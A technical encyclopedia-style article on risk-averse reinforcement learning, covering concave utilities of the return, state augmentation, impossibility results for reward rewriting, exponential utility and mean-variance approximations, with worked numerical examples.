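# Risk-averse reinforcement learning with non-linear utility and mean-variance objectives

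## Risk, return and two ways to make a learning agent cautious

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents give up some average reward for a smaller chance of a very bad result. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves through trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the step was. The agent normally seeks the behaviour with the highest average total reward, but by that measure a robot that usually arrives early and occasionally wrecks itself can score higher than one that always arrives a little late. Some researchers therefore change the quantity that the agent maximises, for instance by passing the total reward through a curved utility function or by subtracting a penalty for its variance. Others keep that quantity and restrict what the agent may try while it is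 learning.

### States, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and does not change over time.

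One run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes it because a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run stops after any given step.

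A value function assigns each state a number that says how good it is to continue from there, which in the standard problem means the average return from that state onwards. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down, entering the bottom exit pays 1, every other move pays 0, and either exit ends the run. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the bottom cell has value 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the top cell 0.81. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation, which gets a state's value from the next reward and the values of the states that may follow:

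V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the average reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′. In the middle cell, moving down is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving up is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent moves down. The choice of γ matters even here. At γ = 0 only the bottom cell has any value, and at γ = 1 both moves from the middle cell are worth 1, so the values no longer show which way to go.

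The equation lets the agent solve a long problem one step at a time, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Most other summaries of the return, including its variance, do not split up so simply. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. Otherwise it has to explore, sometimes taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

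### What the average lets through

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the standard objective risk-neutral because it considers only the mean of the return distribution. They reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which one policy returns 311 + 2γ on average but only 44 + 2γ at worst, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent picks the first policy, accepting a possible shortfall of 266 for one extra point on average.

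Other cases of apparent recklessness are less clear-cut. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot and ends all future deliveries. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

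It seems to me natural to blame the average here, but the horizon is doing much of the damage.

An agent that maximises the average total over 23 or more trips already takes the safe route, because the deliveries lost to an early end outweigh the gain from faster trips. If a discount factor γ is applied once per trip instead, the agent takes the direct route only when γ is below about 0.92. So the designer can fix this particular mistake with a long enough horizon or a high enough discount factor, without making the agent risk-averse.

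That repair does not work for a coin-toss game from the same article by Baumann and colleagues. The agent starts with 100 and stakes a share of its wealth each round; heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. Staking everything makes average wealth grow by 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average just over 110, but only one of them is above the starting sum. After 100 rounds the average is about 13,000 and the median about 0.5. A longer horizon makes things worse, because the average depends on an ever smaller set of lucky runs. In earlier work, the researchers trained a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, on the game. The learned policies lost less than staking everything did, but the agent still ended with less than it started with.

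### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

We can define the terms with a smaller gamble, in which the agent chooses once between a sure 5 and a fair coin flip that pays 11 or 0. The flip has a mean of 5.5, and both outcomes lie 5.5 from that mean, so its variance is 5.5² = 30.25. A risk-neutral agent takes the flip because it pays 0.5 more on average, even though it pays nothing half the time.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that the agent finds as good as the gamble. For the risk-neutral agent, the flip's certainty equivalent is 5.5. A risk-averse agent's certainty equivalent is below the mean, and the gap, called the risk premium, is the average return it would give up to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-averse agent still flips the coin if its certainty equivalent is above 5, say 5.2, but takes the sure 5 if it is lower, say 4.

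How much caution makes sense depends partly on how often the gamble comes round. Over 100 independent flips the total averages 550 against a sure 500, and the chance of finishing below 500 is about 18%, where for a single flip the chance of doing worse than the sure option is one half. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, accordingly regards the plain average as a natural objective when the same policy runs many times and the fluctuations even out. (In the coin-toss game they do not, because each round multiplies what the last one left.)

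Rigter uses medicine as an example of the opposite situation. An aggressive treatment may give most patients the best outcome but seriously harm a minority, and a milder one may be preferable even if most patients do slightly worse. Rigter suggests it would be better still to let each patient choose according to their own attitude to the risks. Someone has to choose the right certainty equivalent, because the probabilities alone don't determine it.

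### Chance and ignorance

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the odds, but often it does not. The literature therefore distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as the next flip of a coin the agent knows is fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of the environment. *SENTINEL* (2021) combines the two in one risk measure and notes that epistemic risk vanishes as the agent learns the MDP, while aleatoric risk persists even when the model is right.

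A single decision can conceal the difference entirely. Replace the coin with an untested lever that pays either 11 on every pull or 0 on every pull, with even odds as to which. The first pull has the same mean and variance as the coin flip. Now give the agent ten rounds:

- With the coin, ten flips average 55, against 50 for taking the sure 5 each time.
- With the lever, one pull reveals everything. A good lever yields 110 in total, and after a bad one the agent falls back on the sure 5 for nine rounds and collects 45, so trying the lever averages 77.5.
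- If a bad lever also destroys the agent, the average drops back to 55.

In the last case, the average payoff is still higher than the guaranteed 50, so a risk-neutral agent pulls the lever, and the first round eliminates half of all such agents.

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish "domain risk" from "exploration risk". Domain risk requires chance, meaning that the same action in the same state could have turned out better. Exploration risk concerns steps that are both undesirable and insufficiently explored. Their example is an agent that falls into a hole. In a deterministic environment, the hole is not a domain risk, because an experienced agent can always walk round it, but it is an exploration risk for a new agent.

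Which kind of uncertainty matters more depends on the application. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that work on risk-sensitive decisions has typically concentrated on chance, and argues that this focus suits autonomous driving poorly because the systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats ignorance as useful for guiding exploration and chance as what a risk-sensitive application must account for. That division is sensible for the harmless lever but works poorly for the lethal one, where ignorance is the reason to stay away.

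Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that many theoretical results assume an ergodic MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, they study an agent that is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. If the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever, such an agent must keep trying everything. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes permanently unreachable for the agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". The theorem covers agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, which is a demanding condition, and it does not apply to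 an agent with some reliable prior knowledge.

### Changing the objective or limiting the trials

The division between the two responses goes back to García and Fernández, whose survey sorted the field into methods that modify the optimisation criterion and methods that modify the exploration process. Their first branch includes:

- worst-case criteria, which maximise the return in the least favourable case;
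- risk-sensitive criteria, such as exponential utility, a particular curved scale for the return, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance;
- constrained criteria, which maximise the average subject to a limit on something else.

The second branch keeps the ordinary objective. It either gives the learner outside knowledge, through a safe starting policy, demonstrations or a teacher who can step in, or uses a measure of risk to guide which actions the learner tries.

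The survey acknowledges that the two approaches are not sharply separate. Changing the objective also changes which actions the agent explores, and a constraint keeps the original objective but limits which policies are allowed. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) deals mainly with the constrained form, in which the agent minimises an average cost while keeping a risk measure below a threshold. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues were still able to use the classification to sort 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022.

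*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) arranged the same material differently. It listed risk-sensitive criteria as one of several approaches to safe exploration, which is roughly the problem of learning without doing serious harm on the way. The others were demonstrations, practice in simulation, exploration within bounds known to be safe, and oversight by a trusted policy or a human. The paper also noted that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* soon did so, introducing a deep Q-network (a neural network that learns action values) that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty and showed safe learning behaviour on a set of simplified Atari games. Research continues on both risk-sensitive criteria, as in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile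 Objectives* (2026), and safe exploration, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

The two arrangements suggest different answers to whether a risk-sensitive objective can make an agent cautious during learning without separate limits on exploration. García and Fernández give reasons to doubt that it can. They find that most methods in their first branch are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of learning, with little attention to safety along the way. In Geibel and Wysotzki's method, for example, the agent learns the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash, so that it can avoid such states. To learn that probability, it has to crash repeatedly. More generally, an agent that starts with no outside knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can label it dangerous.

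The hopeful answer therefore depends on what the agent knows before its first move. Rigter describes an agent that holds a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in and maximises its average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. This accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Such an agent can be wary of the lethal lever without having pulled it, provided that its initial beliefs include the possibility that levers kill. Sometimes very little knowledge is enough. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book, and needs to know little about tigers to see that the book is safer. But a utility function or a variance penalty does not supply such knowledge, so it has to come from elsewhere.

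## Putting a concave utility on the total return

An agent that knows the odds still needs a rule for how much average return to give up for safety. Economists usually write such a rule as a utility function U, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. In reinforcement learning the outcome is the return G of a whole run, and the agent maximises

E[U(G)]

instead of E[G]. The designer picks a U that increases, so that more reward is always better, and that is concave, so that each further point of return adds less utility than the last. Losing 5 points then costs more utility than gaining 5 adds, and the certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(G)]), cannot exceed the mean. This is a static objective, meaning that it applies one risk measure once, to the return of the whole run. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) poses the problem over policies that may use the agent's entire history,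 and that generality turns out to matter.

It also matters whether the utility is applied before or after taking the expectation. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) distinguish E[U(G)] from U(E[G]). The latter suits tasks with several rewards where only the averages over many runs count. With a single reward, U(E[G]) ranks policies as E[G] does, so the agent stays risk-neutral. "Concave utility reinforcement learning" is a different problem, in which the agent maximises a concave function of how often it takes each action in each state, as in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026).

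### How caution changes as reward accumulates

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the exponential, isoelastic and quadratic utilities as the most common risk-averse ones. The choice among them matters most once the agent has collected some reward. Suppose it has collected w and ends its run with the earlier choice between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 11 or 0.

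Exponential utility is U(G) = −exp(−λG), where a higher risk parameter λ means more caution. The reward already collected, w, multiplies the utility of both options by the same factor, exp(−λw), so it cannot change the choice. The agent takes the sure 5 whenever λ is above about 0.033, whether it has 10 points or 10,000.

Isoelastic utility is U(G) = (G^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) for positive α other than 1, and ln G for α = 1. With this utility, the agent becomes less risk-averse as reward accumulates. With the logarithm, it takes the sure 5 while w is below 25 and flips the coin above that. The formula needs positive returns, and for α of 1 or more, utility goes to negative infinity as the return approaches zero. This rules it out for many ordinary tasks. For example, a delivery robot that loses a point per time step can easily finish with a negative return.

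Quadratic utility is U(G) = G − qG², with q > 0. It peaks at G = 1/(2q), beyond which more reward lowers utility, so the designer has to keep all returns below that point. The agent also becomes more cautious as reward grows. At q = 0.01, it flips the coin while w is below 14.5 and takes the sure 5 above that, though most people would consider the opposite sensible with money. Quadratic utility is attractive because its expected value depends only on the mean and variance of the return.

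An agent can reasonably take more risk as its return accumulates if that return behaves like wealth. This is harder to justify for a robot whose return counts deliveries, because a crash does the same damage after the hundredth delivery as after the first.

### Why rewriting the rewards fails

If the designer could find a second reward function R₂ whose return on every run equals U(G₁), where G₁ is the original return, then any standard algorithm could produce a risk-averse agent by maximising the average return under R₂.

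Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible. Their Theorem 2 fixes the states, the actions and a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, and considers all infinite sequences of state-action pairs. If two reward functions rank all these sequences in the same order, then

G₁ = a + bG₂, with b above zero.

The second return can only be a shifted and rescaled version of the first, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged. An increasing U preserves the order of returns, so the theorem applies to U(G₁), which can be a return only if U is affine. This rules out the exponential, isoelastic and quadratic forms for any reward function under which policies can differ in value.

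The reason lies in ties. Take γ = 0.5 and compare a run that pays 1 and then 0 forever with a run that pays ½ forever. Both return 1. A new reward function that keeps the tie must satisfy

R₂(1) + R₂(0) = 2R₂(½),

because the weights on the later zeros, ½ + ¼ + …, add up to 1. So the new reward for ½ has to lie exactly halfway between the other two. Taking square roots instead would score the runs at 1 and 1.41. The general argument goes the same way. When γ is at least 0.5, some mixture of the lowest and highest rewards has exactly the same return as any constant reward between them, and each such tie pins one more point to the straight line. Below 0.5 the mixtures leave gaps and the argument breaks down. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem does too, but point out that practitioners typically use a γ of 0.9 or more.

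The theorem covers every possible sequence, including those that a particular environment never produces. There are exceptions if only the runs that can occur in that environment count. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, in which a single path leads to each state and the rewards stop at the leaves, so the state determines the reward so far, w. Without discounting, the designer can replace each reward r with U(w + r) − U(w), and the new rewards add up to U(G) − U(0) over a run. They give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and because the new rewards would no longer induce the same behaviour in a different environment.

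The theorem concerns the ranking of all runs, but a designer may only need the right policy to be optimal. For any deterministic stationary policy, a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others achieves this, though the designer must already know the policy to write that reward. If the right policy depends on past reward, no reward function on the original states can make it the only optimal policy, because an ordinary reward always has a stationary policy among its optimal ones.

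### Adding the reward so far to the state

The tree works because each state includes a record of the reward collected on the way to it. In any environment, the agent can keep this record itself by treating the pair (s, w) as its state, a method called state augmentation. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the method to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 for conditional value-at-risk (the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes), and to Bäuerle and Rieder, who extended it to general utilities in 2014.

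For a run of H steps without discounting, Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, prove this Bellman equation:

V_h(s, w) = max over a of E[ V_{h+1}(s′, w + r) ], with V_{H+1}(s, w) = U(w)

The reward is included in w instead of appearing as a separate term, and U is applied only at the end of the run. The agent solves the equation backwards from the last step to get a policy that depends only on the step, the state and the reward so far, and that does at least as well as any policy that uses more of the history.

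For example, suppose an agent with logarithmic utility takes two steps. In the first, it receives 10 or 40 with equal probability, whatever it does, and arrives in the same state either way. In the second, it chooses between the sure 5 and the coin flip.

- With 10 in hand, the sure 5 gives ln 15 = 2.708, and the flip gives ½ ln 10 + ½ ln 21 = 2.674. The agent takes the sure 5.
- With 40 in hand, the sure 5 gives ln 45 = 3.807, and the flip gives ½ ln 40 + ½ ln 51 = 3.810. The agent flips.

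The value at the start is the average of 2.708 and 3.810, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 26.03. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat both cases alike. Always taking the sure 5 has a certainty equivalent of 25.98, always flipping has one of 25.58, and choosing between them at random gives a value in between. Conditioning on the first reward therefore raises the certainty equivalent by 0.05 points, which hardly justifies a larger table.

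The gain from remembering earlier rewards can be much larger. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example with two-part rewards, where utility is the smaller of the two totals. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and in the second the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers the first reward, it can choose the other and always get a utility of 4, but without that memory it averages 2.

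An agent does not need to track its accumulated reward w in tasks where w is always the same on arrival in a given state. Vamplew and Foale mention fully deterministic environments and those that give reward only on the final step. Exponential utility does not require tracking w either, because the best action does not depend on past reward.

Discounting complicates the bookkeeping, because a reward now counts for less the later it comes. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, handle this by also giving the policy the number of steps left. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, instead track a quantity c that they call stock, and update it at each step to

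c′ = (c + r)/γ

which expresses past reward in the units of the current step. Stock plus the return still to come then equals the return of the whole run, up to a factor that depends only on time. The method works if that factor does not affect which gamble the agent prefers. Isoelastic utility passes this test, because multiplying every outcome by the same number leaves its rankings alone. Exponential utility fails it, because scaling the returns has the same effect as changing λ.

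### What the record costs

In an undiscounted task where each step pays 0 or 1, w can take only 21 values after twenty steps. With γ = 0.9, it can take more than a million, because each of the 2²⁰ possible reward sequences has a different discounted sum. In practice the algorithm has to round w to a grid. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a grid spacing of Δ, a run of H steps needs about H/Δ levels. A problem with 100 states and 50 steps has 5,000 table entries without w, and up to 2.5 million when w is included with a spacing of 0.1.

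That still takes far less computation than storing whole histories. For a single reward, the running time of Peng and colleagues' algorithm grows in proportion to the number of grid levels, whereas a naive search through all histories takes time exponential in the length of the run. Guaranteeing an error below ε for a utility of bounded slope requires a grid spacing proportional to ε/H, so the number of levels grows with H²/ε. Peng and colleagues used a much coarser grid in their experiments, and their algorithm still beat the alternatives in most settings. But their test environments were deterministic, so the experiments test the value of remembering past reward more than they test risk aversion under randomness.

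Rounding is safe only if U has a bounded slope. Wu and Xu show that the value of an arbitrary policy can jump when w changes slightly, because the policy may switch actions there. With such a U, the optimal value function does not jump. The slope of the logarithm is unbounded near zero, but the slope of ln(x + 1), which Peng and colleagues use in their worked example, is bounded.

Learning from experience also becomes more expensive, at least in the worst case. If L is the steepest slope of U, S the number of states and A the number of actions, Wu and Xu's algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best from about H⁷SAL²/ε² samples of a simulator, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is a factor of H³ above the lower bound for risk-neutral learning. Without a simulator they bound the regret, the total utility lost during learning compared with the best policy. Over T steps it grows as

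√(H⁴S²AT)

times constants for the smoothness of the utility and the rewards, where the risk-neutral lower bound is √(H²SAT). Both grow with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks at the same rate. The gap between them, H√S, is a factor of 500 for 50 steps and 100 states. These were the first such guarantees for general utilities, as far as Wu and Xu knew, and a practical learner may do much better than the bound.

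A neural network can replace the table. Pires and colleagues built a deep agent that takes stock as an input and, after training once, could aim for various specific scores in the Atari game Pong. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) avoids the table of values by having an agent play whole episodes and adjust its policy in proportion to the utility of each episode's total reward. Both approaches still need memory. Vamplew and Foale point out that this need comes from the objective and applies to every type of algorithm, so a policy network that sees only the current state can do no better than the best policy that uses only the current state.

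A less obvious drawback is that an agent that acts on w must still see its rewards after training, whereas an ordinary agent with a fixed policy need not. This is easy to arrange in a video game, but robots that learn to fold clothes or open doors may rely on thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors to measure reward. Vamplew and Foale observe that the designer could no longer leave that equipment in the laboratory. A learned reward model can replace the equipment, but the agent should then train with the model as well. In an extension of their two-reward example, an agent that trains on true rewards and later receives only the model's averages scores 2, while one that trains on the averages chooses a different route and scores 3.

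Adding bonus rewards to speed up learning can cause a similar problem. Under suitable conditions, these bonuses leave an ordinary agent's best policy unchanged, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that they may change it when the agent applies a non-linear utility to the sum of the original and bonus rewards.

### A concave function of each reward

The simplest way to avoid all this is to apply a concave function u to each reward as it arrives. The agent then maximises

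E[ u(r₀) + γu(r₁) + γ²u(r₂) + … ]

and the ordinary Bellman equation works unchanged, with u(r) in place of r. If all the reward of an undiscounted run comes in one step, the result is the same as putting the utility on the return. Otherwise it is a different objective, and a poor stand-in for the original.

One problem with applying a concave utility u to each reward is that it can lower the agent's return even when there is no risk. Let u be the square root, and let the agent choose between a sure 10 in one step and a sure 4 in each of two steps. The first option scores 3.16 and the second scores 4, so the agent gives up 2 points of certain return because u favors rewards spread evenly over time. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that some such mistake is unavoidable. Since u(r) is itself a reward function, it must put at least one pair of sequences in the wrong order unless u is a straight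 line over the rewards that occur.

Applying u to each reward separately can also miss risk in the total return. Suppose each of 100 steps pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. If the agent tosses a new coin at every step, the total is usually within 10 points of 50. If one toss settles all 100 steps, the total is either 0 or 100. The expected sum of u(r) is the same in both cases, whatever the shape of u. Because there are only two possible rewards, an agent that maximizes this sum is risk-neutral here.

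The substitution is easy to make by accident. Markowitz and colleagues start from the utility of the full episode, then switch to single-step utilities to speed up learning. They assume that the objective specifies how utility divides over the steps. In most of their work u is the plain reward, so the switch changes nothing. If the utility is curved, the single-step utilities must add up to U(G), as the increments U(w + r) − U(w) do. Computing those increments requires the record of past reward that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

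### Transforming the temporal-difference error

A more careful substitute works on the agent's surprises. In Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is positive if things went better than expected, and moves Q(s, a) a small way in the direction of δ. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed multiplying positive errors by 1 − c and negative errors by 1 + c, with c between −1 and 1. A positive c gives bad surprises more weight. They took this route because exponential utility offered no obvious rule for learning without a model of the environment, a problem that *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later addressed with a different temporal-difference rule.

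For a single gamble the effect is easy to calculate. The estimate settles where the weighted errors balance, which for the coin flip means

(1 − c)(11 − Q) = (1 + c)Q

and hence Q = 5.5(1 − c). The agent prefers the sure 5 once c exceeds 1/11. As c approaches 1, the value of the flip falls towards its worst outcome, 0.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) extends the rule to any strictly increasing function u, so that the agent moves Q in the direction of u(δ) − x₀, where x₀ is a fixed acceptance level. The estimates provably converge with probability 1 if the slope of u stays between two positive bounds, the step sizes shrink at the usual rate and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition requires the agent to keep trying even risky actions, so the rule gives no protection during learning.

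Shen and colleagues also identify what the estimates converge to. For an uncertain outcome X, define ρ(X) as the largest number m for which E[u(X − m)] is at least x₀. The learned values satisfy

V(s) = max over a of ρ( r + γV(s′) )

This is a nested objective because it applies the risk measure at every step to the value of what follows, whereas E[U(G)] applies the utility once to the total return. A nested objective can assign different values to two gambles with the same odds. Suppose the agent receives 16 if two coins both land heads and 0 otherwise, with c = 0.2 and no discounting. If it sees both coins in the same step, the gamble is worth 2.91. If it sees them one after the other, the value is 6.4 after a first head and 2.56 at the start. E[U(G)] is the same for both versions because their returns have the same distribution.

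The nested rule avoids the worst fault of the per-reward utility. If u(0) = x₀ and nothing is random, all errors are zero once the estimates equal the true returns, so the agent ranks deterministic runs correctly. The rule also needs no record of past reward, because adding a sure amount to every outcome raises ρ by exactly that amount. This same property prevents the rule from reproducing the behavior of the logarithmic agent, which flips the coin only when it is rich.

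Shen and colleagues tested both substitutes as models of human behaviour. Thirty people played 80 rounds of an investment game with three linked decisions per round. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the transformed errors beat ordinary Q-learning by about 500 points, while the per-reward utility beat it by only 23. This is good evidence about how people learn, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good design for a risk-averse agent. Most players were risk-averse about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones, so their best-fitting curves were not concave.

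## Solving for exponential utility with one Bellman equation

With exponential utility, the agent needs no record of past reward, so it can again use one value per state. The method dates back to Howard and Matheson (1972), who maximised the certainty equivalent of the total reward in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They worked backwards from the last step for runs of fixed length. For endless runs, they used policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Neither case involved discounting, which causes most of the difficulty.

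### Why past reward drops out

The recursion for a general utility was V_h(s, w) = max over a of E[V_{h+1}(s′, w + r)], with the utility U(w) applied after the last step. Now let U(w) = −exp(−λw), and suppose that the value at step h + 1 has the form −exp(−λw) D_{h+1}(s). After the last step it does, with D = 1. One step earlier,

V_h(s, w) = max over a of E[ −exp(−λ(w + r)) D_{h+1}(s′) ] = −exp(−λw) · min over a of E[ exp(−λr) D_{h+1}(s′) ]

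The value again has the same form, with

D_h(s) = min over a of E[ exp(−λr) D_{h+1}(s′) ]

As in the single choice between the sure 5 and the coin flip, the factor exp(−λw) is common to all actions and drops out. (The maximum becomes a minimum because of the minus sign.)

D is hard to read, because it measures how bad the future is on an exponential scale. Setting V_h(s) = −(1/λ) ln D_h(s) turns it into the certainty equivalent of the reward still to come:

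V_h(s) = max over a of −(1/λ) ln E[ exp(−λ(r + V_{h+1}(s′))) ], with V_{H+1}(s) = 0

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a certainty equivalent in place of the average. The table needs only one entry per state and step, with no grid for w.

The recursion applies a risk measure at every step, as a nested objective does, but without discounting it is also exactly the static objective. The earlier gamble, which pays 16 if two coins both land heads, shows this. Under the rule that reweighted surprises, its value depended on whether the agent saw the coins together or one after the other. Under exponential utility with λ = 0.1, it is worth 2.23 in both cases. If the agent sees the coins one after the other, the gamble is worth 5.09 after a first head and 0 after a first tail, and an even chance of those two values is worth 2.23.

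When a task never ends, the undiscounted total reward usually grows without limit, so Howard and Matheson compared policies by how fast the certainty equivalent grows. For a stationary policy under which every state can reach every other, let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries p(s′ | s) exp(−λr). In the long run, each step multiplies D by ρ and so adds −(1/λ) ln ρ to the certainty equivalent. If there is a single state and each step gives a reward of 11 or 0 with equal probability, ρ is the average of exp(−λr). At λ = 0.05, the certainty equivalent grows by 4.75 per step, compared with a mean reward of 5.5.

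### No other continuous utility will do

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which measures of an undiscounted return an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards like this. They allowed the algorithm to carry the whole probability distribution of the return from step to step, not just one number. Even so, the measure has to meet two conditions:

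- If the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, it must still prefer A when some fixed chance of a third gamble C dilutes both. Otherwise the best action in one state would depend on what might have happened in another.
- If it prefers A to B, adding the same sure amount to both must not reverse the preference. Otherwise the best action would depend on past reward.

By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous measure that meets the first condition ranks gambles as some expected utility does. The second condition then fixes the shape of U. If adding c to every outcome never changes a ranking, U(x + c) must be a rescaled and shifted copy of U(x):

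U(x + c) = a(c) + b(c) U(x)

For a smooth U, differentiating gives U′(x + c) = b(c) U′(x). Adding c to x therefore multiplies the slope by the same factor for every x, so the slope must be constant or exponential. A constant slope gives the plain average. An exponential slope gives exponential utility, which is risk-averse for λ > 0 and risk-seeking for λ < 0. Marthe and colleagues prove that there are no others among continuous measures.

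The logarithmic agent of the previous section fails the second condition, since its choice depends on the points it already has. Quantiles and the mean minus a multiple of the variance fail the first. Backward recursion can still compute the variance of a fixed policy's return from its first two moments, but it is not guaranteed to find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance. State augmentation avoids the theorem's restriction by redefining the state.

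### Small lambda and the variance

For small λ, exponential utility nearly reduces to a mean-variance objective. Expanding the logarithm in powers of λ gives

ln E[exp(−λG)] = −λE[G] + (λ²/2) Var(G) − (λ³/6) K₃ + …

where K₃ = E[(G − E[G])³] measures skew and is negative when the bad outcomes are the extreme ones. Dividing by −λ,

certainty equivalent = E[G] − (λ/2) Var(G) + (λ²/6) K₃ − …

So a small λ acts like a variance weight κ of λ/2. For a normally distributed return the first two terms are exact. (The formula for that case in the paper by Marthe and colleagues lacks the factor ½.)

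In the choice between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 11 or 0, the approximation gives λ = 1/30.25 = 0.0331 as the point where the agent switches to the sure 5, where 30.25 is the variance of the flip. The exact value is 0.0332. At λ = 1 the approximation is useless because it values the flip at −9.6, although the flip never pays less than 0 and its true certainty equivalent is 0.69.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Expectation* that mean-variance objectives effectively represent the limit of zero risk aversion, and that the terms these objectives omit matter at moderate levels of risk aversion. This is fair if the goal is to approximate exponential utility, but a designer who dislikes variance for its own sake has no reason to care about the omitted terms.

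### Discounting makes the caution fade

With a discount factor, the return is G = r₀ + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step onwards. Then

exp(−λG) = exp(−λr₀) · exp(−γλG′)

and the agent faces the rest of the run with risk parameter γλ instead of λ. Write V_λ(s) for the best certainty equivalent from state s at parameter λ, and suppose for simplicity that the state and action fix the reward. The recursion becomes

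V_λ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−γλ V_{γλ}(s′)) ]

The values at λ depend on those at γλ, which depend on those at γ²λ, and so on without end. Past reward still factors out. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) notes, for a more general model, that the best action depends on the time but not on the accumulated cost.

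The agent's risk aversion fades over time because λ measures risk aversion per point of discounted return, and a point earned at step t adds only γ^t to that return. With γ = 0.9, a gamble over 10 points at step 20 is a gamble over about 1.2 points of discounted return, and an agent with exponential utility is nearly neutral about small gambles.

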